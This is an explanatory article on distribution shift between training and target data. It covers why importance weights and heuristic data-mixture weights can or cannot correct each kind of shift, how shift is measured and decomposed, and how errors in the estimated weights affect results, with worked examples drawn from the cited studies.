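# Distribution shift between training and test data, and why heuristic data-mixture weights fail under it

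## What distribution shift is and what data weights assume

Distribution shift is any difference between the probability distribution of a machine-learning model's training data, including any weights (the training distribution), and that of the data the model is later used or tested on (the target or test distribution). *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of an email spam filter that takes a few years to develop, by which time the spam may have changed. A common response is to weight the training data so that some examples or whole sources count for more than others. Weights can bring the training distribution closer to the target distribution, but only for certain kinds of shift, and only if whoever sets the weights knows things about the target that are often hard to know.

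### The same-distribution assumption

Ordinary training assumes that the two distributions are identical. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ the correct output, $f$ the model and $\ell$ a loss function that measures how wrong a prediction is. The training loss and the target loss are then expected values of the same quantity under two distributions:

$$L_{\text{train}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{train}}}[\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad L_{\text{target}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{target}}}[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

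A developer wants a small $L_{\text{target}}$ but has examples only from $p_{\text{train}}$, so they minimise the average loss over those examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). This average is an unbiased estimate of $L_{\text{train}}$, and also of $L_{\text{target}}$ if the two distributions are the same. In that case, ERM converges on the best available predictor as the sample grows, as Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*. When the distributions differ, this convergence is no longer guaranteed. A larger sample from $p_{\text{train}}$ does not restore the guarantee, because it only makes the estimate of $L_{\text{train}}$ more precise.

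Testing usually relies on the same assumption. When a developer randomly splits one dataset into training and test sets, both come from the same distribution, so the test score can't show how the model performs under shift. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) adds that even a separately collected dataset is an imperfect check. For example, if patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, they will be missing from both studies.

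### Four kinds of shift

A joint distribution of inputs and outputs factors as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$ or $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, and most types of shift are defined by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes while the relation of output to input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Lu and colleagues mention self-driving cars that are trained in good weather but must also work in bad weather. The camera images change, but pedestrians should still be labeled as pedestrians. In label shift, the frequency of classes changes while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, more patients have flu during an epidemic, but flu causes the same symptoms as before.

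In concept shift, the relation between input and output changes. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drink names, which vary by region across the United States. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, give an example of change over time, in which a language model trained before 2023 may still give Paris Saint-Germain as the footballer Messi's club, though the correct answer has become Inter Miami.

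Subpopulation shift means that the same groups or domains appear in training and test data in different proportions. A domain here is a named part of the data, such as web text, code or one hospital's scans. One example in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is land-use classification from satellite images, where the domains are regions of the world.

Papers use different names for some of these shifts. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) calls label shift "target shift". *Shift Happens* (2021) calls it "prior probability shift", following the taxonomy in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012). Kimura and Hino trace covariate shift to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. The kinds of shift also overlap. For instance, label shift is subpopulation shift with each class as its own domain.

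By Bayes' rule, label shift changes $p(y \mid x)$ too, so it is easy to mistake for concept shift. Suppose a symptom appears in 80 per cent of ill patients and 10 per cent of healthy ones. If 1 per cent of patients are ill, someone with the symptom has about a 7 per cent chance of being ill. If 10 per cent are ill, the chance is 47 per cent. The symptom is still as common among ill patients and among healthy ones as before, so anyone who knows the new prevalence can calculate the new chances. There is no such rule for concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks it as the hardest kind of shift for any learning method, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

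### What reweighting can correct

The importance weight of an example is the ratio of its probability under the target distribution to its probability under the training distribution, $w(x,y)=p_{\text{target}}(x,y)/p_{\text{train}}(x,y)$. In this ratio $p_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution that supplied the example, before the weight applies. Multiplying each training loss by its weight turns the training loss into the target loss, because $p_{\text{train}}$ cancels:

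$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{train}}}[w\,\ell]=\sum_{x,y} p_{\text{train}}(x,y)\,\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y)=L_{\text{target}}(f)$$

(For continuous inputs, the sum becomes an integral.) Anything a shift leaves unchanged also cancels, so milder kinds of shift require much less information about the target.

| Kind of shift | What stays fixed | Importance weight | Correctable by weights in principle? |
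|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p_{\text{target}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$ | Yes, given unlabelled target inputs |
| Label | $p(x \mid y)$ | $p_{\text{target}}(y)/p_{\text{train}}(y)$ | Yes, given the target class frequencies |
| Subpopulation | The distribution within each domain | Target share of the domain over its training share | Yes, given the target domain shares |
| Concept | Nothing in general | The full ratio $w(x,y)$ | Only with labelled target data, and only where the new answers already occur in training |

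An example from *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates the last row. Every cat is now labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", while the pictures stay the same. Without new labels, nobody could tell that anything had changed. With labelled target data, one could detect the swap and write down the ratio $w(x,y)$. But the old training set contains no picture of a cat labelled "dog", so reweighting its examples can't correct for the swap.

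### Support

That failure is an instance of a general limit. The support of a distribution is the set of input-output pairs to which it gives a probability above zero, and importance weighting works only if the training support contains the target support. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that when this condition holds, the weighted training loss equals the target loss for every model. When part of the target support lies outside the training support and the loss is always positive, the weighted training loss is strictly smaller than the target loss for every model, because it omits the loss on the cases outside the training support.

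Dockès and colleagues illustrate the point with a dataset for predicting heart failure. Weighting can restore the balance if the dataset has many men and few women, but no weight will help if it has only men, because women then have $p_{\text{train}}=0$ and would need an infinite weight in the formula.

A model can still get the missing cases right by extrapolating. Fang and colleagues trained classifiers on points from two squares of a two-by-two grid and tested them on all four. In one version importance weighting did well, and in another it failed completely. The weighted loss included no points from the other two squares in either version, so the good result depended on how the decision boundary happened to extend into them.

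Gaps in support are easy to create by accident. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. Reweighting the training data could not fix this because it contained no healthy older men. The company lost a significant amount of money.

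### From example weights to mixture weights

Importance weights attach to single examples. Mixture weights attach to domains: they are the shares of training examples or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) that come from each domain, and they sum to one. Koh and colleagues write the training and target distributions as two mixtures of the same domain distributions $P_d$:

$$p_{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d, \qquad p_{\text{target}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{target}}P_d$$

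If every example is labeled with its domain, $P_d$ cancels out of the importance ratio, which leaves $w=q_d^{\text{target}}/q_d^{\text{train}}$. All examples in a domain then get the same weight. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) uses this ratio to correct for groups that are scarce in a training set.

Suppose that code makes up 10 per cent of the training data and 30 per cent of the target, with web text as the rest. Each code example then gets a weight of 3 and each web example a weight of about 0.78. Drawing code 30 per cent of the time gives the same expected loss without example weights. Setting mixture weights to the target shares is therefore a coarse form of importance weighting, which is exact when only the domain proportions change. It cannot correct for changes within a domain, because it uses only one weight per domain. When a domain is much rarer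 in training than in the target, its large importance weight also makes the weighted average noisy.

Many practitioners never compute a ratio, and set what are known as heuristic weights, by rule of thumb:

- Equal shares: each of $K$ domains supplies $1/K$ of the training data.
- Shares by size: each domain supplies data in proportion to how much of it exists.
- Hand-chosen shares: someone picks the numbers by judgement.

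Language-model developers have used all of these, alongside more elaborate methods. Rolf and colleagues show that, however the weights were chosen, the weighted training loss always estimates the loss on some implicit target population, in which each group's share is proportional to its training share times its weight. Equal shares suit a use in which every domain comes up equally often. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes an image classifier trained on 1,000 categories with 1,000 pictures each, then used in a world where people photograph some things far more than others.

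### What a fixed set of weights takes for granted

Someone who fixes mixture weights before training and never revises them (a static mixture) in order to match a target relies on three assumptions.

The first assumption is that the target proportions are known, which is often false. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) bases its tests on the premise that the developer has no information about the target, not even unlabelled examples. Without that information, the developer cannot compute a ratio, and any mixture is a guess about future use.

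The proportions must also stay the same. A shop's recommendation system that worked all winter can keep offering Santa hats long after Christmas. Sometimes the model itself causes the change. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a hypothetical lender whose model uses footwear to predict repayment, because applicants in Oxford shoes have repaid their loans more often than applicants in sneakers. Once the lender starts approving loans on this basis, all applicants wear Oxfords without being any more creditworthy. The relationship between input and output has then changed along with the inputs, so updating the proportions would not be enough.

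The third assumption, perhaps the easiest to overlook, is that data within each domain have the same distribution in training and in use. The formulas above make this assumption by using the same $P_d$ for both. The same textbook chapter describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The engine had drawn every roadside with one simple texture, so the detector learned to look for that texture and failed badly in a real car. This could have happened even if roadside images had exactly the right share of the training mixture. Real data can also change over time, for example when the lenses of traffic cameras slowly degrade.

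### Matching the target and spending a budget

People weight data for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to match the target distribution, so that training minimises the loss on that distribution. The other is to learn as much as possible from a limited number of examples or training steps. These purposes can require different weights even when the target distribution is known exactly.

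Rolf and colleagues work this out for a dataset of fixed size. They assume that the error on group $g$ is roughly $\sigma_g^2 n_g^{-p}$, where $n_g$ is the number of examples from that group, plus a term for the total amount of data and a floor $\delta_g$. If group $g$ makes up a share $\gamma_g$ of the target, the training share that minimises average error on the target is proportional to $(\gamma_g\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}$. For two groups with equal $\sigma_g$ and target shares of 90 and 10 per cent, the small group should supply 25 per cent of the training data if $p=1$, and about 19 per cent if $p=0.5$, which is close to the value they fitted on one image task. The small group's training share exceeds its target share because an extra example reduces error more in a group that has few. A developer who draws 25 per cent of the training data from the small group can still match the loss to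 the target by weighting that group's examples by 0.4 and the others by 1.2.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration?*, separate the two purposes by what happens as the amount of data grows. They call a choice of data advancement if it improves the best result a model can reach, and acceleration if it lets the model reach the same result with less data. In a mathematical model of a simple linear classifier with two domains, extra data from the harder domain lowered the target loss when the data budget was small, but the gain vanished as the budget grew. With unlimited data, the best mixture matched the target.

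Their experiments with language models of 160 million parameters follow the same pattern. When the target weighted seven domains equally, equal shares reached a perplexity of 19.71 (lower is better), and five methods for optimising the mixture ended between 19.66 and 20.17, though one of them had been 3.5 points ahead partway through training. When the target was web text from CommonCrawl, which the researchers had removed from the training pool, all five methods beat equal shares, at 40.2 to 41.1 against 49.19. This was possible because C4, a related collection of web text, was still in the pool. Training data can therefore support a target domain even when that domain is not in the pool by name. The lead showed no sign of shrinking at the largest budget tested, though a finite run cannot establish what happens in the limit.

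Rolf's formula and Wang's classifier give different results in that limit. In the formula, each group's error falls to its own floor $\delta_g$ whatever the mixture, provided that every group keeps growing. The linear classifier must apply one simple rule to two domains that label their inputs differently, so the mixture determines which domain it fits worse. The mixture matters in the limit if the model must trade accuracy on one domain for accuracy on another. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) gives the argument for covariate shift. If a model can express the true relation of output to input, the true parameters give the best expected fit at every input, so they remain optimal however often each input occurs, and there is no bias for weights to remove.

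Dockès and colleagues saw both cases when they predicted smoking status for participants in the UK Biobank health study, using training and test sets with different age distributions. Weighting the training examples towards the test ages improved a linear model but worsened gradient boosting, which is more flexible. They argue that a flexible model already captures the right pattern for both young and old participants, so the weights only add variance.

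## Measuring how far real test data differ from training data

Whether weights can correct a shift depends on what has changed, which a developer can only learn by comparing training data with target data. Comparing inputs is easy because it requires no labels. To measure how much the shift harms performance and find out why, the developer also needs some labelled target data, though usually much less than training a new model would require.

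### Comparing the inputs

The developer first draws a random sample of inputs from the training distribution and another from the target distribution, then trains a classifier to predict which sample an input came from and tests it on inputs held back from its training. If the samples are equally large and the classifier is right only about half the time, it cannot tell them apart. A score well above half is evidence of a shift, and the features the classifier relies on most suggest where to look. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained such a classifier on US census data. One of their training sets contained only people aged 25 or under, while the target was the general population, and the most important feature was age.

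The classifier's probabilities can also be used to estimate the importance weight for covariate shift, $p_{\text{target}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. If $\pi(x)$ is the estimated probability that input $x$ came from the target, and the training and target samples are the same size, the estimate is $\pi(x)/(1-\pi(x))$.

A divergence expresses the difference between two distributions as a single number. MAUVE is a divergence suited to text, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021 to compare machine-written text with human text. A language model turns each text into a vector, and an algorithm groups the vectors into a limited number of cells, so that each sample becomes a list of cell frequencies, $P$ or $Q$. MAUVE then uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average log ratio of probabilities, to compare each list with blends of the two, $R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$. The two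 KL divergences, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, trace a curve as $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, and the MAUVE score is the area under this curve. The score ranges from near 0 when the samples hardly overlap to near 1 when they are alike.

Two finite samples from the same distribution differ a little by chance, so any measured divergence needs a baseline. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared 72 pairs of random samples from one collection of chatbot prompts. The average MAUVE score was 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so on such data even a score of 0.90 would be hard to attribute to chance.

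A developer with labels for both the training and test data can test for each kind of shift separately. The method in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) tests for changes in the inputs, in the outputs, in the inputs given the output, and in the output given the inputs. It uses the same type of statistic for each test, so the sizes of the shifts can be compared.

### Splitting a drop in performance

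None of these numbers gives the cost of a shift. Cai and colleagues therefore start from the drop in a model's performance and split it by cause. Let $R_{\text{train}}(x)$ be the model's expected loss at input $x$ when outputs follow the training relation, and $R_{\text{target}}(x)$ its expected loss when they follow the target relation. The two can only be compared at inputs that occur on both sides, so the method uses a shared distribution $s$ that favours inputs common to both:

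$$s(x)\propto\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)+p_{\text{target}}(x)}$$

The increase in loss from training to target is then the sum of three differences:

$$L_{\text{target}}-L_{\text{train}}=\big(\mathbb{E}_s[R_{\text{train}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[R_{\text{train}}]\big)+\mathbb{E}_s[R_{\text{target}}-R_{\text{train}}]+\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[R_{\text{target}}]-\mathbb{E}_s[R_{\text{target}}]\big)$$

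The first difference is large if the target has more of the inputs that the model already did badly on in training. The second is the effect of concept shift, and the third is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training. We can't sample from $s$ directly, but we can approximate it by using the classifier to weight the examples we have. With equal numbers of training and target examples, each training example gets a weight proportional to $\pi(x)$ and each target example a weight proportional to $1-\pi(x)$.

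Suppose a hospital trains a model on data in which 80 per cent of patients are younger and 20 per cent are older, then uses it where the proportions are reversed. Under the formula, the shared distribution is half younger patients and half older ones.

| Mix of patients | Relation of output to input | Error, younger | Error, older | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (80/20) | Training | 10% | 20% | 12% |
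| Shared (50/50) | Training | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Shared (50/50) | Target | 15% | 30% | 22.5% |
| Target (20/80) | Target | 15% | 30% | 27% |

The average error rises by 15 points. Changes in the mix of patients account for 7.5 of these points, 3 at the first step and 4.5 at the last. The changed relation accounts for the other 7.5, which arise between those two steps.

This split is partly a convention, because it depends on the distribution used to compare the two relations. The changed relation would account for 6 points if the hospital used the training mix and 9 if it used the target mix. Cai and colleagues report that their conclusions were not very sensitive to their choice of shared distribution. Weighting also may not recover the whole input part, since older patients may be harder for any model to predict.

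Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, predicting employment under shifts whose cause they knew. When people aged 25 or under were merely over-represented in training, the method attributed the drop in accuracy to the change in inputs, and reweighting the data raised accuracy on the target data from 69 to 80 per cent. When the training data contained nobody over 25, it attributed most of the drop to unfamiliar inputs. Training on samples from all ages then raised accuracy from 66 to 73 per cent.

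Another model, trained on West Virginia data without education level as an input, was 70 per cent accurate in West Virginia and 61 per cent accurate in Maryland, where education levels differ. The split attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Adding education as an input raised accuracy in Maryland to 70 per cent. A concept shift can therefore come from a change in a variable that the data do not record.

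*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) formally describes a limit of any such split. If a target input never occurs in training, the training relation between inputs and outputs is undefined there, so no amount of data can show whether it changed. The method of Cai and colleagues attributes the loss on such inputs to unfamiliarity, whatever the real cause. Chen and Xia instead match training inputs to nearby target inputs and compare the outputs of each pair. This gives a defined answer, but the answer depends on what counts as near.

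### Shift in real prompts

Seegmiller and Preum measured how large the shift is for language models and how much it harms their performance, using a framework called LENS (LLM Evaluation under Natural prompt Shift). Their data come from WildChat, which contains about a million queries from people who received free access to OpenAI models in return for sharing their data. They kept about 479,000 opening prompts classified as English, with the models' replies, from April 2023 to May 2024.

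They built 192 pairs of training and test data from these. In 64 pairs, the test prompts come from a later period than the training prompts. In another 56, the training and test prompts come from different groups of users, defined by when a user first appeared and how many queries they sent per day. In the remaining 72, the prompts come from different places, out of nine that include California, Paris and Tokyo.

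The pairs use 27 training sets. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set, which produced 81 models. They compared each model with an oracle that had the same base model but was trained on prompts from the same period, group or place as the test data. For each pair, both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie.

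| Training and test differ in | MAUVE (random baseline 0.96) | Oracle wins (loss rate) | Shifted model wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss rate, meaning the share of head-to-head comparisons that the oracle won, was 73 per cent. For user groups it was 88 per cent in the paper's summary and 87 per cent in its full results. These figures do not measure a fall in accuracy, since a model could lose 88 per cent of comparisons with answers that are each only slightly worse. Evenly matched models also lose some comparisons. Across time, the oracle won 44 per cent and the shifted model 37 per cent, so an even split of those wins would have given each about 41 per cent. Using older prompts therefore did make the model worse, but only modestly, and the gap tended to grow with the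 delay between training and test.

MAUVE scores do not account well for the difference between these results. By MAUVE, user groups were more alike than time periods, yet the oracle won twice as often across user groups. Prompts from California and Tokyo had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average across time periods, but the model trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77 per cent of comparisons.

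The design explains some of this, because in the time pairs the oracle learned from all prompts up to the test period, including those the shifted model had learned from, so the two training sets were similar. In the other pairs, the training sets came from separate groups or places. The researchers tested each pair of groups in both directions and the oracle won both ways, so better data in some groups cannot explain the lopsided results. But the researchers report no loss rate for models trained on two random samples of the same prompts. Without that baseline, it is hard to say how much of the 87 or 88 per cent is due to shift.

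The study has other limits. Its models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. The 14-billion model did no better than the 7-billion one, but that range is too narrow to show whether larger models would do better. GPT-4o's judgments may favor certain styles of answer over more useful ones. Users are identified only by IP address, which several people may share and one person may change. A few heavy users could dominate a group, and the researchers found the same template repeated several times in heavy users' prompts. One of their examples from Paris is in French despite the language filter, so language may account for part of the very low MAUVE scores between places.

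The choice of measure also matters. Seegmiller and Preum computed perplexity too, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. By that measure, the distance between user groups (0.0075) was smaller than the distance between random samples (0.0086), so perplexity alone would have suggested that the groups did not differ. The researchers suspect that the models were pretrained on so much text that few prompts were hard to predict.

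### How often the relation itself changes

LENS measures how much shift hurts performance but does not separate the causes, and it did not test whether reweighting old prompts would have reduced the harm. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied Cai and colleagues' split to WhyShift, its collection of natural shifts in tabular census and traffic data from different places and years. In 169 pairs of training and target data, accuracy dropped by more than 8 points. Concept shift accounted for most of the drop in 80 per cent of these pairs according to the introduction, and in 87.2 per cent according to the results section. It accounted for over 60 per cent of the drop in 70.2 per cent of the pairs.

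The split varies widely across seven of their examples. The last column shows how well a straight line fits the relationship between accuracy on training-side data and accuracy on the target, across 22 algorithms with 200 settings each (1 is a perfect fit).

| Task | Training to target | Drop in accuracy, points | Share due to concept shift | Fit ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
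| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Residential moves | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Input shifts were prominent only in the researchers' comparison across years, so they created the shift from younger to older people by sampling. When a change in the inputs accounts for most of the drop in performance, a model that does well on data from the training distribution tends to do well on the target data too. Choosing the model with the best ordinary test score is much less reliable when the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

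These percentages describe only shifts that had already hurt model performance. The 169 pairs are also not independent, because each setting compares one source with many targets. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025), by largely the same team, covered a larger collection of eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Concept shift was still the most common kind, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

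Liu and colleagues suspect that concept shift is common in tables because tables leave out much of what determines the label. A person's income, for example, depends on local economic conditions that no census column records. A photograph or a passage of text usually contains most of what is needed to label it, so they expect strong concept shift to be rarer in images and text unless the labels are very noisy. Their figures for tables should not be applied to a language-model mixture.

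### Why weights do not fix a concept shift

If the hospital in the earlier example weighted its data so that older patients made up 80 per cent, the model would learn more about them, but from outcomes that follow the old relation. Weighting can correct some concept shifts, but finding the right weights requires labelled target data, and weighting was attractive mainly because it avoided collecting many labels.

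Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, express the limit of reweighting as the lowest combined error that a single model can reach on the weighted training data and the target. If that error is high, the two require incompatible answers, and they conclude that no reweighting method can be expected to estimate the target error accurately or adapt the model reliably.

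A developer can also help by adding a missing input, as in the Maryland case, or by collecting labels where the relation has changed most. To find those places, Liu and colleagues fit one model to the training data and another to the test data, weighting both samples towards the shared distribution. They then train a small decision tree to predict where the two models disagree. The California and Puerto Rico models disagreed greatly on college-educated people in business and educational jobs.

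In *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025) keep the old model and use labelled target data to learn a correction that depends on only a few features. In COVID-19 data, their method detected that respiratory failure became less strongly associated with hospitalisation after the Omicron variant appeared. The correction identifies which relation to update, and learning it takes fewer target examples than training a new model if only a few relations have changed.

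### When a measured shift matters

Comparing inputs can miss a damaging shift. *Explanation Shift* (2022) describes a case with two independent inputs that follow the same normal distribution. In training, the output is $a+\alpha x_1+\beta x_2$ plus noise, and in the target data $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are swapped. The distributions of the inputs, the outputs and the model's predictions all stay the same, so a test on any of them alone would find no shift. But with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=3$ and inputs of variance 1, the swap raises the model's mean squared error by 8, compared with a total output variance of 10 excluding noise.

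Summary statistics can also miss changes in the inputs. In an example from Amoukou and colleagues, one distribution puts half its probability at −1 and half at 1, and the other puts half at −2 and half at 2. Both have a mean of zero, but they share no values.

A measured shift does not always reduce accuracy. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) measures shift in eight tabular tasks using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, averaged over all inputs. Three tasks scored 0.86, but test accuracy was 8.7 points lower than validation accuracy in one of them and 13.1 and 63.4 points higher in the other two. Accuracy can rise under shift when the test data contain more of the common classes.

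What changes in the data often matters more than how much it changes. In a controlled experiment in *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026), changing the class frequencies in training by a KL divergence of up to about 0.29 lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to the inputs lowered it by about 2 points, and noise of 0.15 caused severe and erratic failures. A divergence computed from class frequencies alone would not have detected the noise.

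Chen and Xia's theory gives one reason why size is a poor guide to cost. Suppose each training example $(x,y)$ is matched with a target example $(x',y')$. The change in loss is then bounded by

$$|L_{\text{target}}-L_{\text{train}}|\le K_x\,\mathbb{E}[d(x,x')]+K_y\,\mathbb{E}[d(y,y')]$$

where $d$ measures distance and the constants $K_x$ and $K_y$ limit how fast the loss can change with the input and the output. The same movement of inputs can do much more harm to a model whose predictions change steeply. Because this is only an upper bound, a large shift may also do no harm at all.

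Reducing a measured shift may not improve performance. Cai and colleagues examined DANN, a training method that makes a network's internal features hard to tell apart between training and target inputs, on satellite images from the WILDS test suite. Compared with empirical risk minimization (ERM), less of the performance drop came from shifted features, but more came from a changed relation between features and labels, and DANN did no better overall.

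The most direct sign that a shift matters is a higher loss on a small labelled sample of target data. For language-model mixtures, the gap in loss on each domain serves a similar purpose. Without target labels, a developer has to assume something about how the training and target data are related. Amoukou and colleagues weight the training data so that each input variable, and the model's own predictions, fall into ten bins in the same proportions as in the target data. They then use the weighted loss to estimate target error. They report estimates 30 to 70 per cent better than those of earlier methods, provided that one model can do well on both the training and target data.

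The size of the input shift may also indicate how large the unobserved changes are. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) examined two large projects that repeated the same studies at many sites, and used the measured shift in inputs to bound the unobserved shift in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Its prediction intervals were reliable, whereas intervals that assumed no shift were not. This is an empirical pattern in those projects, and the example of swapped coefficients above shows that it can fail.

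Finally, a real shift may matter less than a shortage of data. Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, study data that drift through many small random changes. If past period $k$ gets weight $\beta_k$, the expected excess loss in the next period is proportional to

$$V(\beta)+r\sum_k \beta_k^2$$

where $V$ is the mismatch that remains between the weighted past and the next period, and $r$ grows as the number of examples per period falls. With two past periods of equal size, pooling them gives a second term of $r/2$, and using only the recent one gives $r$. Dropping the older period therefore pays only if it reduces $V$ by more than $r/2$. With few examples per period, a developer can be right to keep old data even after a test has shown that they differ from the new.

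## Importance weights and what happens when they are wrong

The weighted training loss is an unbiased but often noisy estimate of the target loss when the importance weights are correct, and an estimate of the loss on some other population when they are wrong. The method goes back to Shimodaira's 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*.

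### An unbiased estimate and a worked example

Under covariate shift, the importance weight is $w(x)=p_{\text{target}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. Multiplying a training loss by its weight gives a weighted loss whose expected value is the target loss $L_{\text{target}}(f)$, because $p_{\text{train}}$ cancels. The average over $n$ training examples, $\hat L_w(f)=\frac1n\sum_i w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$, therefore has the same expected value, but it can be far off for any one training sample.

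The argument applies to a model fixed before anyone looked at the sample. A model chosen to minimise the weighted loss will tend to look better on that sample than it really is. Kimura and Hino describe importance-weighted cross-validation, which trains on part of the data and weights the losses on the rest. In theory the resulting estimate is almost unbiased, though they cite experiments in which estimates for weighted models were consistently too low.

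Suppose a developer has 1,000 training examples, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and expects the target to be half and half. The weights are $0.5/0.9=0.556$ for A and $0.5/0.1=5$ for B. A model has an average loss of 0.10 on A and 0.40 on B. Its unweighted loss is 0.13, and its weighted loss is

$$\frac{900\times0.556\times0.10+100\times5\times0.40}{1000}=0.25$$

which is the correct figure for a half-and-half target.

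This correction costs precision, because 100 examples now carry half of the total weight. The effective sample size measures the cost:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{900\times0.556^2+100\times5^2}=360$$

The formula is exact if every example's loss has the same variance. If the loss counts mistakes, and the model gets 10 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B wrong, losses vary more in B and weighting reduces precision a little more than the formula implies. With the group sizes fixed, the standard error is about 0.025 for the weighted estimate and 0.010 for the unweighted one. About 300 examples drawn directly from the target would give as precise an estimate as the 1,000 weighted ones.

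Now suppose the developer was wrong and the target is 95 per cent A. The true loss is $0.95\times0.10+0.05\times0.40=0.115$. The weighted estimate is too high by 0.135, and the unweighted one by only 0.015. In this example, the unweighted estimate is closer whenever A makes up more than 70 per cent of the target. More training data would not help, since it would only make the weighted estimate of 0.25 more precise.

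### Estimating the ratio

The weights above came from two known proportions. For images or text, nobody knows $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ or $p_{\text{target}}(x)$, and estimating either one is hard when inputs have many dimensions.

Sometimes the developer knows how the training data were selected. Kimura and Hino give the weight in that case as $P(s=1)/P(s=1\mid x)$, where $s=1$ means that an example was selected. If a collector took 900 of the 1,000 members of group A in a population and 100 of the 1,000 members of group B, the overall selection rate was 0.5, and the weights are again $0.5/0.9$ for A and $0.5/0.1$ for B. This formula requires that selection depended only on the recorded inputs.

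More often, the developer has a sample of unlabelled target inputs and gets the weights from the odds of a classifier that tells them from training inputs. Let $\pi(x)$ again be the probability that input $x$ came from the target. If the samples differ in size, with $n_{\text{train}}$ training inputs and $n_{\text{target}}$ target inputs, the odds need a correction:

$$w(x)=\frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{target}}}\cdot\frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)}$$

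Suppose the developer in the example has 200 target inputs, 100 from each group. Among B inputs, 100 come from training and 100 from the target, so $\pi=0.5$, the odds are 1, and the weight is $5\times1=5$. Among A inputs, 900 come from training and 100 from the target, so $\pi=0.1$, the odds are $1/9$, and the weight is 0.556.

The odds are sensitive to small errors in $\pi$ when $\pi$ is close to 1. A probability of 0.98 gives odds of 49, and 0.99 gives odds of 99, so an error of one percentage point roughly doubles the weight. Inputs with $\pi$ this high are common in the target and rare in training, so they already get the largest weights.

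Other methods fit the ratio without a classifier. Lu and colleagues describe least-squares importance fitting, which looks for a function $g$ with a small average squared distance from the true ratio $w$. The true ratio is unknown, but $\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[g\,w]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[g]$, so apart from a constant the squared distance depends only on averages that the developer can compute:

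$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[g(x)^2]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[g(x)]$$

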